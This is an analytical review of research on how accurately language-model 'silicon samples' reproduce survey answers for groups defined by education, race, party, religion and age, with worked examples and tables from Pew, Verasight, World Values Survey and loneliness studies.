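If most adults have no degree, a model that gives every group the population average will tend to be less accurate for graduates than for people without degrees. Suppose 60% of adults have no degree, and that 50% of them support a policy, compared with 60% of graduates. The average is then 54%, which is 4 points from the people without degrees and 6 points from the graduates. A model that does worse for people without degrees must therefore be making some other mistake. This reasoning doesn't hold for finer categories, because people who never finished school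 are few and may be far from the average. Sampling noise doesn't help explain worse results for people without degrees either, since the larger group has the more precise benchmark.

This argument also applies to the World Values Survey results, where people without a university education are the larger group in most countries. It is the main reason to take the education finding more seriously than the others. The finding appears both in models' default answers and when models are given personas, and two of the usual benign explanations predict the opposite.

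Some of the errors Ratto describes would be harmful in practice. On certain questions, the models erased differences between groups in access to services and other lived experiences. Suppose that 30% of poor people and 10% of rich people say they went without medical care last year because of the cost. A simulation that gives 15% for both groups would be off by only 5 points for rich people, but it would halve the rate for poor people and show no link to income. A health department relying on it would see no reason to direct help towards poor people.

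### Black Americans

Pew Research Center built digital twins of survey respondents and compared their answers with real polls. The twins were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*), so the extra detail in their profiles evidently didn't remove the problem. Smith also reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

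An earlier experiment by Verasight, an American survey company, shows how exaggeration can produce a large error for Black respondents in particular. Verasight sells access to panels of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing. Its researchers wrote personas for 1,500 people who had answered a real survey, listing their demographic traits and party, and had GPT-4o-mini predict their answers to three questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that the estimate of Donald Trump's approval was off by about 4 points for the whole sample, while errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points.

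Futurism reports that the model overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. Most Black Americans do disapprove of Trump, so the model got the majority view right, but it missed much of the minority who don't. A campaign using these figures would conclude that Trump had hardly any Black voters to win or lose.

Sampling noise can't explain an error of this size. A representative sample of 1,500 adults would include about 180 Black respondents, and by the formula given earlier, noise alone would produce an average error of about 3 points. The most extreme figures are less reliable. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that subgroup errors in this first test averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. In a subgroup of ten, even a perfect simulation would appear to be off by about 13 points on average.

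The results for Black Americans are therefore fairly consistent, and they don't seem to come from giving everyone the average answer, which would understate Black disapproval of Trump rather than exaggerate it. Distance from the average could explain the gap in accuracy that Ratto found for minorities, but not an error in this direction. This kind of exaggeration would presumably make simulations least accurate for people whose traits suggest opposing views, such as Black Republicans.

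### Republicans and Democrats

Noise is very unlikely to explain Pew's result for Republicans, because any national survey includes so many of them. Republicans also aren't a socially disadvantaged group, so the groups a model simulates badly aren't necessarily the ones society treats badly.

One possible reason is the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in the default answers of tuned models. If the profile has too little effect, simulated Republicans end up too close to liberal opinion, while simulated Democrats are less distorted because the default answers are already closer to their views. Alternatively, the model may respond too strongly to the party label and produce Republicans who never dissent from the party line. Correcting one of these errors would make the other worse. Pew's finding that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups favours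 the second explanation, but the same may not be true of differences between parties.

Verasight's latest experiment found a different result for political party. Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They sampled 1,000 adult citizens from Census Bureau records, which list traits such as age, race, education and income but not political views. They used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight respondents to fill in each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. Then they gave GPT-5.4 the profiles and asked for the probability of each answer to 16 questions.

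| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Education groups | 7.6 to 9.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

The errors for racial and age groups were mostly in the high single digits. So in this experiment the errors were larger by party than by race or education, and larger for Democrats than for Republicans. The simulated members of both parties were also too moderate. Because this moved Democrats to the right and Republicans to the left, the errors partly cancelled in the national figures, which therefore look much more accurate than the figures for either party.

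The way Morris and colleagues built their simulated respondents may explain this pull towards the middle better than the language model, which they blame. They trained a separate statistical model to predict each political trait from a person's demographics and location. Suppose that among people of a certain age, race, education and neighbourhood, half are Democrats and half voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. In reality, these are nearly all the same people. But if the researcher draws party and vote separately, about half of the simulated Democrats will have voted for Trump. Even a language model that answered perfectly for each profile would then make Democrats as a whole look far too moderate.

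Two details support this explanation. Morris and colleagues were surprised that the same pull didn't affect Black people, young people or graduates, who also lean clearly towards one party. Those traits came from real people's Census records, so they didn't need filling in. To check the traits they did fill in, Morris and colleagues compared the national totals with real polls and found an average error of 3.6 points. That comparison can't reveal unlikely combinations of traits, because the totals for Democrats and Harris voters can both be right even if the traits were given to the wrong people.

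If this is what happened, the experiment shows little about how well GPT-5.4 answers as a Democrat. Pew's result is better evidence about party, because each digital twin's profile combines traits that occur together in a real person. The figures for race and education are less vulnerable to this problem. They suggest that even with a newer model and a much more elaborate method, errors are still larger for these groups than for the public as a whole.

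### Religious groups

Researchers have published less about religion. The default answers that Santurkar and colleagues collected from models shifted after post-training, away from the views of Protestants and Catholics and towards those of non-religious people. This suggests that a weak persona would now misrepresent religious people more than others.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) tested models with the recorded profiles of real American survey panellists. The models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. If 60% of religious people and 40% of non-religious people support a policy, a simulation that gives 45% and 55% is wrong by 15 points for each group and also wrong about which group is more supportive.

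This doesn't rank faiths by accuracy, and the size of a gap between groups doesn't show which group the model got wrong. It also partly conflicts with two of the results above. Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, while these models shrank them. Ratto found that models erased differences in lived experience, but *Necessary for What?* found that they preserved similar differences. Some of the disagreement may be due to the questions, since whether someone owns a home is easier to guess from a profile than whether they can get a doctor's appointment.

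## Do the same groups lose out across models and topics?

Ratto's results, which varied by topic, and the large errors Smith reported for Black adults fit the common view that language models favour dominant groups and misrepresent everyone else. If that is generally true, most models should simulate people without degrees less accurately than people with degrees on most subjects, including untested ones.

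Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, dispute that the same groups lose out across topics. They agree that models can't replace survey respondents, but think critics are probably wrong to blame social bias. They argue that a model's answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary too little, and that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. A model could then simulate a group badly on one question and well on another.

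### One answer for almost everyone

This account of Boelaert and colleagues' study comes from Da Silva and colleagues, who later repeated it. The human benchmark was three waves of World Values Survey interviews, held between 1995 and 2018 in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. Boelaert and colleagues split the respondents in each country and wave by sex, age, education, employment and marital status, then merged rare combinations until every group had at least 20 people. This produced 687 groups, or 639 for political ideology, because one Russian wave did not include that question.

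The four questions covered happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services, and whether most people can be trusted. The prompt read like an interview transcript in which the respondent had already given their age, country, education and other details, and the model filled in the last answer. The main models were GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now old.

Boelaert and colleagues rated the language models' answers mediocre or worse for most groups. A simple linear model based on the same demographic traits did better, and randomly shuffling the real answers did only slightly worse than the language models. The language models also made the groups too alike. On happiness, the median distance between two groups' answers was 0.115 among real people and 0.033 for Mixtral.

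A model's error in simulating a group depended mostly on how far the group's real answers were from the model's average answer. This distance explained up to 95% of the variation in error, and it mattered more than demographic traits in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question.

A model that gives the same answer for every group can be least accurate for different groups on different questions. Suppose it estimates that 60% of every group trusts other people, when the real figures are 65% for graduates and 45% for people without degrees. The errors are 5 and 15 points. On another question it estimates 30% for every group, and the real figures are 50% for graduates and 35% for people without degrees. Now the errors are 20 and 5 points, because the estimate is closer to the figure for people without degrees.

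The 95% mostly follows from the lack of variation between the model's answers for different groups. If a model gave every group the same answer, a group's error would equal its distance from that answer by definition, and the figure would be 100%. The result also doesn't show that the single answer is close to one group or another at random. If it is usually close to what graduates think, as Santurkar and colleagues found for the default answers of tuned models, people without degrees will lose out more often than not, even though the model gives every group the same answer.

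Some groups can also lose out consistently for reasons unrelated to their social standing. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey. The models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A". When the order of the options was randomised, their answers shifted towards an even split, whatever the model's size or training data. Models like these will look most accurate for groups whose real answers are evenly spread.

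Four questions are too few to tell random bias from a moderate, consistent one. Suppose models simulate people without degrees less accurately on 65% of all survey questions. In a random sample of four questions, there is still a 44% chance that this happens on two or fewer.

### The same test on newer models

Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the published results by running the archived answers through their own software. They then tested seven newer models: six with downloadable weights and roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. With fine-tuned versions, the four questions and two ways of getting answers, they had 164 combinations to score.

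Structure, which measures how well the simulation captures which groups are alike, was the weakest of the three components in 159 of the combinations. Its median was 0.06 out of 1. In 30 combinations the underlying correlation was zero or slightly negative, but never below −0.026, so the models hadn't learned the real pattern but weren't reversing it either.

Making models respond more strongly to the profile may not be enough, because too little variation between groups is not the only problem. In 43 of 52 combinations with unmodified newer models, the differences between groups were too small. In the other nine they were too large, and only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so the models were mostly distinguishing the wrong groups.

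The figure of 159 out of 164 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the combinations come from only eight underlying models and more than half are fine-tuned variants. The benchmark also averaged about 39 real respondents per group, so some of the differences between human groups are sampling noise, which no model could reproduce.

But noise can't be the whole explanation. On religious attendance, where GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-5.6 Terra had a Population Fidelity Score of 0.726. None of the three components can exceed 1, so its structure score must have been at least 0.726³, or 0.38. A model can therefore score much higher than 0.06 against the same human data, at least on that question.

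The comparison with GPT-3 also suggests that the problem is shrinking. Da Silva and colleagues made 120 comparisons within categories such as retired people or Mexicans. Terra had the better structure score in 109 of them, but the better score for the amount of variation in only 25. The models differ in many ways besides when they were released, so it isn't clear what produced the improvement.

### Do the losers stay the same?

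The breakdown by category bears more directly on who loses out. These are average accuracy scores across the four questions and 148 combinations, leaving out the old Mixtral model:

| Trait | Group | Accuracy | Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | 0.783 | Mexico | 0.749 |
| Education | High | 0.769 | Low | 0.760 |
| Employment | Working | 0.758 | Unemployed | 0.778 |
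| Marital status | Married | 0.754 | Divorced or separated | 0.795 |
| Sex | Men | 0.762 | Women | 0.771 |

Models simulate people with jobs slightly less accurately than the unemployed, and men slightly less accurately than women, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they favoured dominant groups across the board. They do simulate Americans more accurately than Mexicans, which fits that pattern. The education gap is under 0.01, which fits poorly with the most consistent result in the studies of social groups, that models simulate less educated people least accurately. However, these are raw accuracies, and da Silva and colleagues didn't compare them with a separate baseline for each question and group in this breakdown.

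In the same breakdown, the ranking of categories changes from run to run. Da Silva and colleagues calculated the Population Fidelity Score separately for each employment category, and the gap between the best and worst category in a run averaged 0.270. If the same categories came first and last in every run, averaging each category's scores over all runs would leave that gap unchanged. Instead, it shrinks to 0.104, with homemakers at 0.275 and students at 0.171. The gap also shrinks from 0.179 to 0.066 for education and from 0.054 to 0.011 for sex. Most of the gap in a typical run therefore seems specific to that run's model, question or method.

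Some of the gap is noise, since picking the best and worst of several imprecise scores exaggerates it. But the models' scores were quite stable when da Silva and colleagues repeated the runs, with correlations of about 0.89 or more between the rankings on each question. So "random" in the machine-bias account means that a model's error on one topic is a poor guide to its error on the next, not that the error changes with each run.

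Other studies find a more consistent pattern. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) had models generate social networks, then checked how much contact each simulated group had with Democrats and Republicans. Some groups had too much and others too little. The errors varied somewhat by model, but the pattern across groups was relatively consistent and didn't disappear in larger models. This is some evidence that the same groups lose out across models, but the study covers only one topic, so it can't show whether they would also lose out on others.

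*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) covers 84 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American political survey. The question and the demographic group alone predicted, to some extent, how accurate the simulation would be. Errors can therefore differ from question to question without being random, and a researcher could in principle learn which kinds of question produce errors for which groups.

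Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found no large gaps in accuracy by gender, age group or household stage. They simulated members of a Dutch survey panel with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 500 people for each of two prediction tasks. Accuracy depended more on the question than on the model, and was highest where people mostly agreed and lowest for people whose answers were unusual.

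Jia and colleagues didn't compare people by education, income or ethnicity, where the evidence for disparities is stronger. They also prioritized panel members who had answered many questions, and these people may be easier to simulate. If unusual answers are more common in a small group, the model would simulate its members less accurately on average, even if group membership itself made no difference.

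### Predicting the effects of experiments

In the *Nature* study led by Ashokkumar, GPT-4 predicted how much a message or other treatment would change people's answers. According to Steve Bickley of QUT, it did broadly well across demographic groups, though some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples. It also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

The advantage for white people fits the first view and agrees with Pew's result for Black adults. The advantage for Republicans is harder to reconcile with Pew's findings, since its digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans. Both findings can be true, because an error in the level of support can cancel out when measuring a change in support, just as it can when measuring the gap between two groups.

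The party ranking can also change within a single model. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports errors by group for a small Llama model before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the Wasserstein distance averaged 0.188 across strong, moderate and leaning Republicans, and 0.176 across the same three groups of Democrats. Afterwards, it averaged 0.148 for Republicans and 0.150 for Democrats. The ranking flipped, but the gaps were so small that neither party was clearly at a disadvantage. White people had no advantage over Hispanic people before fine-tuning either, with distances of 0.268 and 0.264 respectively.

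### How a group can lose on average and win on most questions

The two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose a model makes these errors, in percentage points (the numbers are made up):

| Question | Graduates | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 6 | 4 |
| Happiness | 7 | 5 |
| Religious attendance | 5 | 4 |
| Confidence in banks | 8 | 6 |
| Went without medical care because of cost | 4 | 14 |
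| Behind on the rent | 6 | 15 |
| **Average** | **6** | **8** |

Which group the model simulates less accurately depends on the question. The model is more accurate for people without degrees than for graduates on four of the six questions, but its average error is a third larger for people without degrees. A researcher who had asked only the first four questions would have concluded that the model was worse at simulating graduates.

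Differences in survey topics may explain part of the real disagreement. Boelaert and colleagues asked about three attitudes and one habit, while Ratto's surveys also covered health, employment and access to services, where poverty affects the true answer more directly. Differences in the models may also contribute, since Ratto tested three leading models and most of those da Silva and colleagues tested are small. Nobody has yet run both sets of questions on both sets of models.

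The average also depends on which questions it includes. A housing charity cares about the rent question, so a model that is accurate only about its clients' happiness would be of little use to it.

### Choosing a model

If models consistently favour dominant groups, their past errors help predict their future ones. A company could test several models on old surveys and choose the one with the smallest gap for people without degrees. It could also correct the results. If a model understated hardship among poor people by about 10 points on 20 earlier surveys, it would be sensible to add 10 points to its estimate on the next one.

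If Boelaert and colleagues are right, that correction could easily make things worse, and a good record on old surveys says little about a new subject. The company would have to check the model against real people on each topic. The Population Fidelity Scores of four unmodified models, with answers generated in full, give some support to this more pessimistic view:

| Model | Happiness | Political ideology | Religious attendance | Social trust |
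|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.373 | 0.270 | 0.726 | 0.416 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.352 | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.363 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.072 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.488 | 0.285 | 0.000 | 0.233 |

Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model da Silva and colleagues tested, did best on happiness but scored zero on religious attendance, so its happiness score did not predict how it would do on religion. The choice of model still matters somewhat, because Terra and Muse-Glimmer never scored close to zero.

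Published results may not hold even when the same model is tested again. When da Silva and colleagues reran Mixtral with compressed weights and different software, the average error in its generated answers fell by 0.135 on social trust and rose by 0.052 on religious attendance. When they read the model's probabilities directly, the old and new runs were equivalent on all four questions.

Combining models is another option, but it helps less if they make the same errors. Suppose four models are each typically wrong by 12 points about a group, and their errors are independent. Their average will typically be wrong by about 6 points. But if all four share an 8-point error, averaging doesn't reduce it. The consistent errors in the political networks suggest that models share some of their errors.

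A company might instead try to adapt a model to the population it cares about. Da Silva and colleagues tested this with a method called CultureLLM. They fine-tuned six models for Germany and for Mexico on World Values Survey questions and many paraphrases of them. They paired each question and paraphrase with an answer based on the country's overall results. None of the four test questions was in the training data.

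The Mexican versions moved closer to the average Mexican answer, by 0.038, but their Population Fidelity Score within Mexico fell by 0.010 on average and rose in only 18 of 48 comparisons. The German versions also improved within Germany in only 18 of 48. The models' answers now varied even less between groups. The median score for the amount of variation fell from 0.616 to 0.421 in Mexico and from 0.754 to 0.496 in Germany. This is unsurprising, because the training data gave one answer for the whole country and contained nothing about how a Mexican student differs from a Mexican widow.

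The effects were also inconsistent. German fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-31B's happiness score within Germany by 0.371, but no model improved on all four questions with both methods of getting answers.

### What data would decide between them

The dispute needs the same groups, several models and a lot of questions. The error for group g, with model m, on question q, can then be split into parts:

$$e_{gmq}=a_{mq}+b_g+c_{gm}+d_{gq}+r_{gmq}$$

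Here a is the model's error on that question for everyone, and b is the group's extra error across all models and questions. The terms c and d are the group's extra error with that particular model and on that particular question, and r is the remainder. If models systematically favour dominant groups, b should be clearly positive for disadvantaged groups. If the machine-bias account is right, b should be close to zero for every group, and most of the differences between groups should come from c, d and r. Sampling noise inflates r, so a researcher has to subtract it before comparing the terms.

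A simpler check is to rank the groups by error on half the questions and see whether the ranking holds on the other half. Four questions are too few for either check. If a group does worse on 60% of questions, a researcher needs about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Errors on questions about the same topic tend to be correlated, so the number needed in practice is higher.

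*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) has part of the design needed to answer this question. It uses two sets of climate experiments, one from 12 countries and one from 27, to test eight group comparisons that the researchers fixed in advance. It tests them separately for each model, and separately for errors about individuals and errors about treatment effects. It also corrects for the chance that one of the eight comparisons will look significant by luck. But all the data is about climate change, so it can't show whether the same groups would lose out on questions about health, money or religion.

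## Are older people simulated less accurately?

The studies described so far disagree about age. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' default answers matched people over 65 poorly, Gao and colleagues found a better match for people aged 50 and over than for younger people, and Jia and colleagues found no large gap by age in a Dutch panel. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, tested this more directly by having models answer as members of an age group. In the survey they used, younger adults are lonelier than older adults, contrary to a common stereotype.

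### Loneliness in four countries

The human benchmark is the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Respondents said how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever or never", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often", so totals run from 3 to 9. Li and colleagues compared people aged 18 to 34 with people aged 65 and over, 1,720 respondents in all. The younger group was lonelier in every country, with gaps ranging from 0.89 points in Italy to 1.30 in Sweden.

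Li and colleagues tested Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra with three kinds of prompt. The persona prompt told the model to answer as one adult living in a certain country in late 2022, aged either "18 to 34" or "65 or older". The second was the same but left out the age. The third, the direct estimation prompt, asked what share of an age group would have each total score. They wrote three wordings of each prompt and ran every version 50 times, for a total of 9,000 runs.

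These are the average scores for Poland. Li and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Poland | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 and over | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.38 | 4.27 | −1.10 |
| Mistral, persona | 4.90 | 6.27 | 1.37 |
| Terra, persona | 5.61 | 6.00 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, persona | 4.37 | 3.74 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, direct estimation | 4.86 | 4.72 | −0.14 |
| Terra, direct estimation | 4.77 | 4.18 | −0.59 |
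| DeepSeek, direct estimation | 4.58 | 4.18 | −0.41 |

When given a persona, Terra overestimated loneliness by 0.23 points for young Poles and 1.73 points for older ones. A charity relying on these estimates would conclude that older Poles are lonelier than young ones and might direct its money to them.

Younger people are lonelier than older people in France, Italy and Poland, but Mistral reversed this order in all three countries with all three wordings, and Terra did so in Italy and Poland. In all four countries, both models overstated older people's loneliness by about 0.6 to 2.0 points, while their averages for younger people were within about half a point of the real ones. So most of these two models' error was in simulating older people.

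### An accurate gap between two wrong averages

DeepSeek got the order of the two age groups right everywhere. In France, its gap between older and younger people was −0.93, very close to the real −1.00. But its averages were too low for both groups, at 4.34 instead of 5.05 for younger people and 3.40 instead of 4.06 for older people. These errors, −0.71 and −0.66, are so similar that they almost cancel out in the gap.

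The lowest possible score is 3, so an average of 3.40 means at least 60% of the simulated older French people answered "hardly ever or never" to all three questions. DeepSeek therefore made loneliness among older people look rare, even though it got the difference between the age groups nearly right.

Averaging the three wordings also made the French result more accurate than any single wording would have been. One wording gave a gap that was 0.55 points too high, and the other two gave gaps that were 0.20 and 0.17 points too low. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the average gap was only 0.06 points too high.

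### Estimating older people's answers instead of playing them

Direct estimation did much better for older people. Averaging the size of the errors over the four countries gives these figures, in points on the loneliness scale:

| Model | Persona, 18–34 | Persona, 65+ | Direct, 18–34 | Direct, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Terra | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

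Terra was wrong by 1.3 points when it answered as an older person but by only 0.1 when it estimated how older people would answer, so it didn't lack information about them. With direct estimation, both Terra and DeepSeek were more accurate for older people than for younger ones.

We can't be sure that playing a respondent caused the difference, because the answer format changed too. The persona prompt asked for three answers, while direct estimation asked for seven probabilities. The models may also have seen the survey's results in training, which would presumably help them more when estimating population figures than when answering as one person.

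For DeepSeek in France, the better method depended on the measure. Persona prompting estimated the gap between the two groups more accurately, with an error of 0.06 points compared with 0.62 for direct estimation. But direct estimation was closer to each group's average loneliness, with a mean error of 0.31 points compared with 0.69 for persona prompting. A researcher who checked only the gap would have chosen persona prompting, even though it was worse at estimating how lonely people are.

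Stating an age in the persona often made the simulation less accurate. A prompt without an age produces the same average for both age groups, so its average error must be at least half the real gap between them. In Poland, half the gap is 0.55 points, and Mistral and Terra both had exactly that error when the prompt left out the age. When the prompt included it, their errors rose to 1.24 and 0.98. Across the 12 combinations of model and country, personas with an age had an error below half the gap only once, while direct estimation did 11 times.

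### How stable the loneliness results are

Terra's answers depended heavily on the wording. In Sweden, it portrayed older people as 1.70 points less lonely than younger people with one wording and 0.90 points lonelier with another. Reversing the order of the options also changed Terra's gap between the age groups, from 0.50 to −1.67, in a small check in France with six runs for each age group and order. Mistral still portrayed older people as lonelier when the order was reversed. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this check in Italy or Poland, so Terra's reversals there may partly depend on the order of the options.

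When DeepSeek simulated older people with one wording, only 41 to 44 of its 50 answers per country were usable. Several of the rejected answers contained low scores, so including them might have lowered its averages even further.

The personas also gave only a country, an age group and a date, without the sex, education or household details that many silicon samples include. A model might well answer more accurately if told that a woman is 70, married and living near her children than if told only that somebody is "65 or older". All the prompts were also in English.

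### Whose values the models share

Most earlier research on age examined models' default answers. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of six models, now long out of date, with those of six age groups in the World Values Survey. In the United States, the models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people, with exceptions such as questions on happiness. The tendency was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

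For each of 13 categories of values, Liu and colleagues ranked the age groups by their distance from the model, then measured how steadily the rank changed with age. Ranking can make trivial differences look large. If the distances rose in equal steps from 1.00 for the youngest group to 1.05 for the oldest, the ranks would run from one to six. For the version of ChatGPT they tested, the age trend was statistically significant in only 6 of the 13 categories, even at a lenient 10% threshold.

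They also told ChatGPT to answer as an American of a given age. This did not improve its answers in 8 of the 13 categories, but it did help with some questions. For example, the simulated older people correctly reported getting their news from the radio more often.

More recent evidence doesn't support a general lean towards the young. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the default answers of ten newer models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. On average, the models matched both the youngest and the oldest generations less well than they matched the population as a whole. But the pattern varied so much between models that the average describes few of them well, and Wightman and colleagues conclude that how well a model matches young and old people depends mainly on which model is used.

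*Value Portrait* (2025) tested GPT-4o with personas from four age groups: 20–39, 40–59, 60–79 and 80 and over. In the European Social Survey, older people care more about tradition, conformity and security, and less about achievement, pleasure and excitement, with differences that grow steadily with age. GPT-4o's answers mostly didn't show these trends. The human scores came from a standard questionnaire, while GPT-4o's came from how much it agreed with replies to everyday requests for advice, so the levels aren't strictly comparable. But a good simulation should still have reproduced the direction of such steady trends.

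### Two surveys with interviews in person

González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, used a face-to-face Chilean survey of 1,482 adults. They gave models each person's region, age, sex, education, occupation and other details, and in one version their political views as well. Their comparison by age used only GPT-4o-mini and 16 questions, mostly about trust in institutions.

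The F1-score measures agreement by combining how often the model is right when it predicts an answer with the share of people who gave that answer that it identifies. Agreement was highest for people aged 45 to 59, about 3.4 points above the reference group. For people aged 60 and over, it was about half a point above the reference group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

González-Bustamante and colleagues describe the reference group as people aged 18 to 29. But they analysed eight overlapping subsamples (urban, rural, men, women and four age groups), and their equation appears to include the rural and male subsamples in the reference group too. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two older groups, where people aged 60 and over are about 3 points behind those aged 45 to 59.

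Even that difference may have nothing to do with how well the model simulates older people. On trust in political parties, three models had the same accuracy, 94.0%, and the same precision, 88.3%. Precision here is the share of predictions of each option that were correct, averaged across options and weighted by how many people chose each one. If 94% of people gave the most common answer and a model predicts that answer for everyone, its precision is 94% for that option and zero for the rest, so the weighted average is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%. The models evidently gave the same answer for everybody. GPT-4o-mini's scores for trust in Congress fit the same pattern. As with the education gap that Gao and colleagues found, the higher score for Chileans aged 45 to 59 may only mean that they agree with one another more.

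Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, asked about behaviour instead of attitudes, using eight yes-or-no questions on services such as video streaming, social networks and generative AI. They simulated about 8,000 South Koreans with each of two models and compared the answers with those from a national survey conducted through in-home interviews.

Gemini 3.5 Flash answered as if older people made little use of digital services. Its error on streaming shifted about 10 points towards underestimating use with each decade of age, and its estimate for people in their sixties was 64 points too low. Yet its average error across all eight services was smallest for people aged 70 and over, at 11.5 points, compared with 20.5 for people in their forties. This is probably because few people over 70 use some of these services, so assuming they use hardly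 any is often correct.

EXAONE, a model from the South Korean company LG, tended to answer yes, and it overstated the use of social networks among women aged 70 and over by 42 points. Designers using it could wrongly assume that most of these women are easy to reach on social networks. Gemini could lead designers to conclude wrongly that people in their sixties don't want a streaming service.

Some of Gemini's errors come from how a question was worded. The survey described short videos with a term that Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, Gemini's overall figure for watching short videos rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. They didn't check whether the age pattern also changed, so the errors on that question aren't good evidence of a stereotype about older people.

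### Warm, wise and unassertive

In *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, Hong and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe the personality of a person of a given age, from 10 to 90 in steps of ten. They collected 100 descriptions for each age and used software to score the sentences for warmth and competence.

The descriptions of older people were mostly flattering, with many mentions of generosity, resilience and wisdom. But the competence score peaked at 30 and declined from 60 onwards, and positive words for assertiveness fell from about 7% of the words in descriptions of 30-year-olds to less than 3% at 90. A check for insulting language would miss these declines because negative words were rare at every age.

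Hong and Choi studied personality descriptions, not survey answers, and had no human benchmark. Their results therefore show how GPT-4o writes about older people, but not whether it would answer a survey wrongly as one of them. Explaining survey errors by stereotypes after the fact is also risky. The stereotype of the lonely pensioner fits Mistral's results, and that of the contented grandparent fits DeepSeek's. If a stereotype can be found for either error, naming one doesn't explain much. Li and colleagues say that their experiment can't establish the cause.

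### Simulated older people in health and technology research

Some researchers already use simulated older people to design products and services. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tests financial and fashion websites on simulated users. One persona is a retiree in their 70s with "typical digital skills for your age". The persona doesn't specify what those skills are, so the model has to fill them in.

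The researchers chose this persona partly to check whether the simulation reproduces the known result that older people tend to have a worse experience of online banking and shopping. However, a model that exaggerates older people's difficulties would also pass this check. Suppose younger users fail at 10% of tasks and older users at 20%. A simulation in which older users fail at 60% would correctly show them failing more often, but it could lead a designer to remove features that most older customers use without trouble. Gemini's errors in South Korea make this a realistic concern.

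*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) simulates a person with dementia whom a caregiver is helping with everyday tasks. It is meant to help developers of care technology, who have very little data on how people behave at each stage of the disease. Experts in dementia care judge whether the simulated behaviour is realistic. This is a sensible check when no survey exists, and it can catch a simulated patient whose behaviour doesn't fit the stage of the disease. But experts who judge one conversation at a time can't tell whether the simulation produces each kind of behaviour as often as real patients do.

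*Elder-Sim* (2026) presents a platform for "elderly digital twins", with fine-tuning on data derived from CHARLS, a long-running Chinese survey of health and retirement. It aims to keep each twin's personality stable, which is useful in a long conversation but does not ensure accuracy. For example, a simulated widow who is equally cheerful in every session may still be far more cheerful than real widows.

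### What "65 and over" merges

Li and colleagues' older group runs from 65 to 100 and includes both people who still work and people in their nineties who need daily care. Luhmann and Hawkley (2016), a German study that Li and colleagues cite, found that loneliness was higher among young adults and the very old than among people in between.

This could account for part of the error. Suppose people aged 65 to 79 average 4.0 on a loneliness scale, people aged 80 and over average 5.0, and a quarter of the group is 80 or over. The group's average is then 4.25, close to the real figure for Poland. If a model answers every "65 or older" prompt as an 85-year-old would, its average is 5.0, which is right for people of 85 but 0.75 points too high for the group. For this to explain Terra's average of 6.00 in Poland, the very old would have to be much lonelier than the young, which seems unlikely.

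Merging age groups can also hide opposite results. In the Korean survey, Gemini badly underestimated streaming use among people in their late sixties, but its average error was smallest for people over 70. A single over-65 group would combine these results. The studies also define "older people" using different minimum ages (50, 60, 65 or 70), which may explain some of their disagreement.

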